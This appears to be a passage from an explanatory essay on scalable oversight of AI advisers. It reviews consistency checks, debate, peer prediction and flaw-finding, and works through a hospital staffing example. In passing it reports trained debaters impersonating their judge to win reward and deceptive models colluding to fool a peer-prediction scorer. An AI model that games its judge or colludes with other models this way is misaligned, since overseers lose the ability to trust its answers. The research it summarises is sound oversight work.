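### Consistency checks

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, search for answers that cannot all be right. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. In general, they look for questions *x* whose relationship *P* guarantees some relationship *Q* between the true answers *y*:

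*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⟹ *Q*(*y*₁, *y*₂, …).

If a system's answers violate *Q*, at least one of them is wrong, though the check does not reveal which.

They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating a board without pawns doesn't affect the game, but it changed Leela's rating by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent of 200,000 artificial positions. In one position from a real game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at zero after Black played it. When Leela searched eight times as many positions per evaluation, failures were three to seven times rarer. A program that looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling.

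GPT-4 contradicted itself far more often when forecasting. Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. The table gives the share of checks it clearly failed.

| Check | Original prompt | With the opposite question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording does not change the forecast | 12.5% | 17.3% |
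| Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) × Pr(A) | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The increases in the last two rows may be due to chance, but there is no sign that fixing one kind of contradiction fixed the others. Models newer than GPT-4 are probably more consistent. Developers can train models to pass particular checks, so an overseer would benefit from using some that the developer has not seen. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists more checks, such as Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B).

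Consistent advice can still be wrong for the environment. Suppose the reservoir forecaster learned from records that end before the company built the upstream dam. It gives a 2 per cent chance of a flood this week and a 98 per cent chance of no flood, however the manager words the question. Its probabilities all come from a single model of the river, so they obey the rules of probability. But if the dam has raised the real chance of a flood to 10 per cent, both figures are wrong.

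Fluri and colleagues found 78 cases out of 1,560 in which GPT-3.5 denied a suspect bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. The absence of such contradictions doesn't show that decisions are good, because a judge who denied bail to everyone would also avoid them.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge picks the winner. They hoped that each debater would expose the other's errors, making the truth the best way to win. They had tried it only on a simple image-recognition task, and they acknowledged that debate does not deal with distribution shift. For example, if both debaters learned about a river before it was dammed, neither will mention the dam.

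The benefit of debate depends on the task. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested it on nine tasks with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They compared it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and with letting the judge answer alone. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It beat the unaided judge when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. On maths, science and logic questions, where everyone had the same information, debate gave little or no advantage to judges weaker than the debaters, and the weakest judge did better alone.

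Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument added little. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but both conditions are easy to test on problems with known answers.

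People may benefit more from debate than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, then read an argument and chose again.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
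| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, while the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not. Debate helped people correct mistaken beliefs, but random guessing would have been right half the time, so 57.6 per cent is still a poor basis for an important decision. Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading one debate improved people's answers to a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the *p*-value was 1.0, so the rise is not evidence of the transfer of benefit they describe.

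Developers can also use debate to train models. In the maths study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a model was rewarded for convincing a weaker judge. Without a critic, it soon learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent, then fell as its rewards rose. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed there. A model trained on the correct answers peaked at 77.3 per cent, so adding a critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap. However, critics without a word limit won almost every time by writing at length. The researchers think debaters trained this way will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

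Most overseers have one model's answer to judge rather than a debate, which puts them in the position of a judge in consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. In experiments described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. An overseer can ask a second system to criticise the first, but then she has to check the criticism. Weak judges may find it easier to follow two systems that try to settle their differences step by step. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this method improved on debate by 6.3 per cent for the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones.

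### Peer prediction

Peer prediction does without a judge of the answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give several models the same question and reward each answer for helping a separate model predict the others. If *Aₛ* is the answer being scored and *Aₜ* is another model's answer, the score is

log Pr(*Aₜ* given *Aₛ*) − log Pr(*Aₜ*).

Suppose the predictor gives another model's answer a 20 per cent chance. If reading *Aₛ* raises this to 50 per cent, the score is ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. If it lowers the chance to 10 per cent, the score is −0.69. The idea is that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who hasn't is less able to guess what a better-informed person will say.

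If everyone starts with the same background beliefs, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues prove that this remains approximately true when beliefs differ, if the groups of models are large and varied.

The test covered 37,079 questions. A predictor with 360 million parameters scored an honest model with about 7 billion parameters higher than its deceptive copy on 78.5 per cent of questions. But a predictor with 3 billion parameters favoured the honest copy of the same model only 44.3 per cent of the time. Small models that judged the answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

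The value of peer prediction also depended on the subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. Researchers could calculate these correlations only because they had the answers. An overseer who used peer prediction on a new kind of question would not know whether higher scores tended to go with higher accuracy, as in biology, or lower accuracy, as in general knowledge.

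Honest models can also give bad advice if they share a mistaken belief. The proof is only about whether models report what they believe. Five forecasters trained on the river's old records would predict one another's answers very well, but like the analysts who all worked with the same agent, they would agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. Deliberate collusion is a problem too. When at least two of four models were deceptive, one predictor rewarded the deceptive answers, although a smaller predictor did better.

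### Ruling out wrong answers

A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem is not the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such judgments to estimate an AI system's accuracy. Each question has *K* possible answers, one in each specialist's field. A randomly chosen specialist says whether the answer in her field is right. Usually she says no, which rules out that answer.

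Suppose there are four options and the system is right 70 per cent of the time. When it is wrong, there is a one in three chance that the specialist has ruled out the very option it chose. She therefore catches a third of the 30 per cent of answers that are wrong, and the system avoids the ruled-out option *q* = 90 per cent of the time. Working backwards,

accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2) = 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

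Ruling out an option provides less information than giving the right answer, so in this example the method needs about 3.9 times as many questions for the same precision.

On a set of medical abstracts, the method estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8 per cent, close to the 70.4 per cent calculated from full answers. On financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate was 26.6 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent from full answers. With 16 options, an error of one percentage point in *q* changes the estimate by 15 points. In both tests, Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' replies from the known answers instead of asking specialists, so the study does not show how often a real cardiologist would wrongly rule out heart disease.

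The method also assumes the right answer is on the list. If a patient has a disease that nobody listed, every specialist will correctly say no. With four options, the formula would then estimate the system's accuracy at 25 per cent even though it was always wrong. A hospital could reduce this risk by asking all the specialists about a few cases, because if they reject every option for a case, its list needs another option.

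### Finding the actual error

Most tests of oversight measure whether a judge rejects a wrong answer, but not why. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, AAAI 2026), models had to say whether long solutions were flawed and, if so, what was wrong with them. Experts had marked the errors in these solutions. The first column of results below uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms, so it is not directly comparable with the percentages in the second.

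| | Telling sound from flawed (F1) | Finding the actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions: best model | 0.94 | 80% |
| Medical questions: one clinician | 0.55 | 34% |
| Graduate-level science: best model | 0.80 | 69% |
| Right verdicts on code for faulty reasons: best model | – | 40% |
| Right verdicts on code for faulty reasons: human experts | – | 26% |

On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as some other models at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at finding the error. The last two rows cover arguments that reached the right verdict on a piece of code for the wrong reasons. Both models and people often missed the flaws in these arguments. Experts also disagreed with one another about them, so some of the low scores may reflect unclear cases.

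A judge who rejects answers for the wrong reason may do well in one environment and badly in another. For instance, a judge who distrusts long solutions will look perceptive wherever long solutions happen to be wrong. An overseer can reduce this risk by asking the judge to name a specific error and then checking that error herself.

### A winter staffing plan

Research on ecological rationality adds a different kind of check, which is whether the adviser suits the environment where people will use its advice. Suppose an AI system advises a hospital to cut its emergency nurses from ten to eight on Sunday to Thursday nights this winter and move the other two to afternoons. The hospital needs one nurse for every eight arrivals, so eight nurses can handle 64. The system forecasts about 55 arrivals a night and a 5 per cent chance of more than 64. The hospital manager cannot follow how it reached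 these figures.

She starts by separating the forecast from the choice. Staff can check the forecast by counting arrivals every morning, but counting can't settle how the hospital should weigh shorter afternoon waits against the risk of a dangerous night. If the hospital decides that the harm of one understaffed night is ten times the benefit of moving the nurses for one day, the plan is worthwhile when the chance of a busy night is below 10 per cent.

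The manager can use some of the oversight methods here. She asks separately how many busy nights to expect in four weeks, and the system predicts one, which is roughly consistent with a 5 per cent chance per night. She also asks the heads of several specialties, none of whom could judge the plan as a whole, whether it would fail in their area. The head of children's care finds that on Tuesdays it leaves only one nurse trained to treat children, although the rules require two, and the system changes the roster.

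Next she asks where the system's accuracy was measured. The supplier reports an average error of 4 per cent, but that figure is for total daily arrivals at 40 other hospitals. She then asks a second AI system to criticise the plan and learns that a neighbouring hospital stopped taking emergencies at night eight weeks ago, which she confirms by phone. Only the 40 Sunday to Thursday nights since then resemble the coming winter.

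She compares the system on those nights with a simple baseline, the number of arrivals on the same night a week earlier. The system is off by five patients on average and the baseline by six. The system is closer on 24 of the 40 nights, but a result that good would happen at least 13 per cent of the time if the system were no better than the baseline.

The plan depends more on the busy nights, and six nights, or 15 per cent, were busy. If each night independently had a 5 per cent chance of being busy, six or more busy nights would occur only about 1.4 per cent of the time. The system replies that four of the six fell in one week, when a burst pipe closed a local clinic. The manager confirms this. Without that week, there were two busy nights in 35, or about 6 per cent. But people can find a special reason for almost any bad week after the fact, and winter may bring other accidents. She decides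 that 5 and 15 per cent are equally likely to be the true figure, which gives an average of 10 per cent, the hospital's limit.

She then tests the system in an altered environment, much as Nagel did with artificial market returns. She adds 12 arrivals to every night in the hospital's records from a chosen date, as if another emergency department had closed. After a week, the system's forecast has risen by only three, and it takes five weeks to rise by 11. The baseline adjusts fully after one week. She now knows to use the baseline for the first month after any sudden change, though she has tested only a change she thought of.

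Finally, she arranges a four-week trial of the plan, with two extra nurses on call. Before the trial begins, she writes down how many busy nights would end it. The table shows how often each limit would stop the trial.

| The trial ends after | If the true chance is 5% | If the true chance is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 busy nights | 26% | 82% |
| 3 busy nights | 8% | 60% |

She chooses two, because stopping a good plan for a few weeks is less serious than continuing a dangerous one. She will also stop the plan if another nearby department closes, or if arrivals exceed the forecast seven nights in a row. If arrivals were equally likely to fall above or below the forecast each night, the chance of their exceeding it on all seven nights of a given run would be less than 1 per cent.

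Staff also record how many patients leave without treatment. If people stay away at night because they hear the waits are long, the forecast of quiet nights will come true for a bad reason. Fluri and colleagues warn that their consistency checks are not designed for predictions that influence their own outcomes.

Suppose exactly one of the 20 trial nights is busy. The chance of that result is 38 per cent if the true figure is 5 per cent, and 14 per cent if it is 15 per cent. The manager should now think it about 73 per cent likely that the true figure is 5 per cent, which lowers her average estimate to about 7.7 per cent. She adopts the plan for the rest of the winter and keeps the same conditions for stopping it. She has not needed to understand how the system makes its forecasts.

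### Good advice that fails the checks

A system that is better than people may be right for reasons nobody can follow, and checks like these could lead an overseer to reject its advice. Comparing the system with a baseline is less likely to cause this than demanding explanations, because the comparison depends only on results. Neonatal nurses who could not explain how they detected infections would have passed such a test.

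But a good adviser can easily fail a short comparison. Suppose a system is closer than the baseline on 60 per cent of nights, and the manager requires it to be closer on at least 15 nights out of 20. It would pass only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a system no better than the baseline. An equally strict test over 200 nights would pass the better system about 79 per cent of the time. Failing a short test is therefore weak evidence that the advice is bad, and the overseer can keep scoring the system without following its advice.

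Two studies offer some evidence on how often critics cause people or models to reject good advice. Elasky and colleagues found that in the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted a smaller share of the wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as before. In one version of the 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, the adviser chose its own answer. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing when the adviser was wrong and slightly worse at agreeing when it was right.

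Even a small increase in wrongful rejections matters if the adviser is very good. Suppose the adviser is right 95 per cent of the time, and a critic leads the overseer to reject another 8 per cent of its wrong advice and 2 per cent of its right advice. In 1,000 recommendations, the critic prevents 4 mistakes but leads the overseer to reject 19 good recommendations. The critic is worth using only if a mistake is at least about five times as bad as a missed opportunity. That may well be true in an emergency department, but probably not when choosing which of many cheap experiments to run.

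The judges in both studies were AI models, and the questions had known answers. Nobody has measured how often people would reject sound arguments that are too advanced for them. There may be reason for concern, because when Carro and colleagues had panels of similar AI judges discuss a debate, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, which is a reason for an overseer who uses AI judges to choose varied ones.

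Rejecting advice means choosing an alternative, which needs the same checks. The hospital may have set its ten-nurse roster years before the neighbouring department closed, and may never have compared ten nurses with eight or twelve. If neither plan has a relevant track record, familiarity is a poor reason to prefer the old one.

The hospital manager can run a trial because staffing decisions repeat and are reversible. The reservoir manager cannot run a four-week trial of tonight's release. She can look at how the system did in similar storms and test it on altered histories, but if she learns little from this, she may have to fall back on the painted mark. That will sometimes mean rejecting a recommendation that would have saved the town, and she will have no way to find out.
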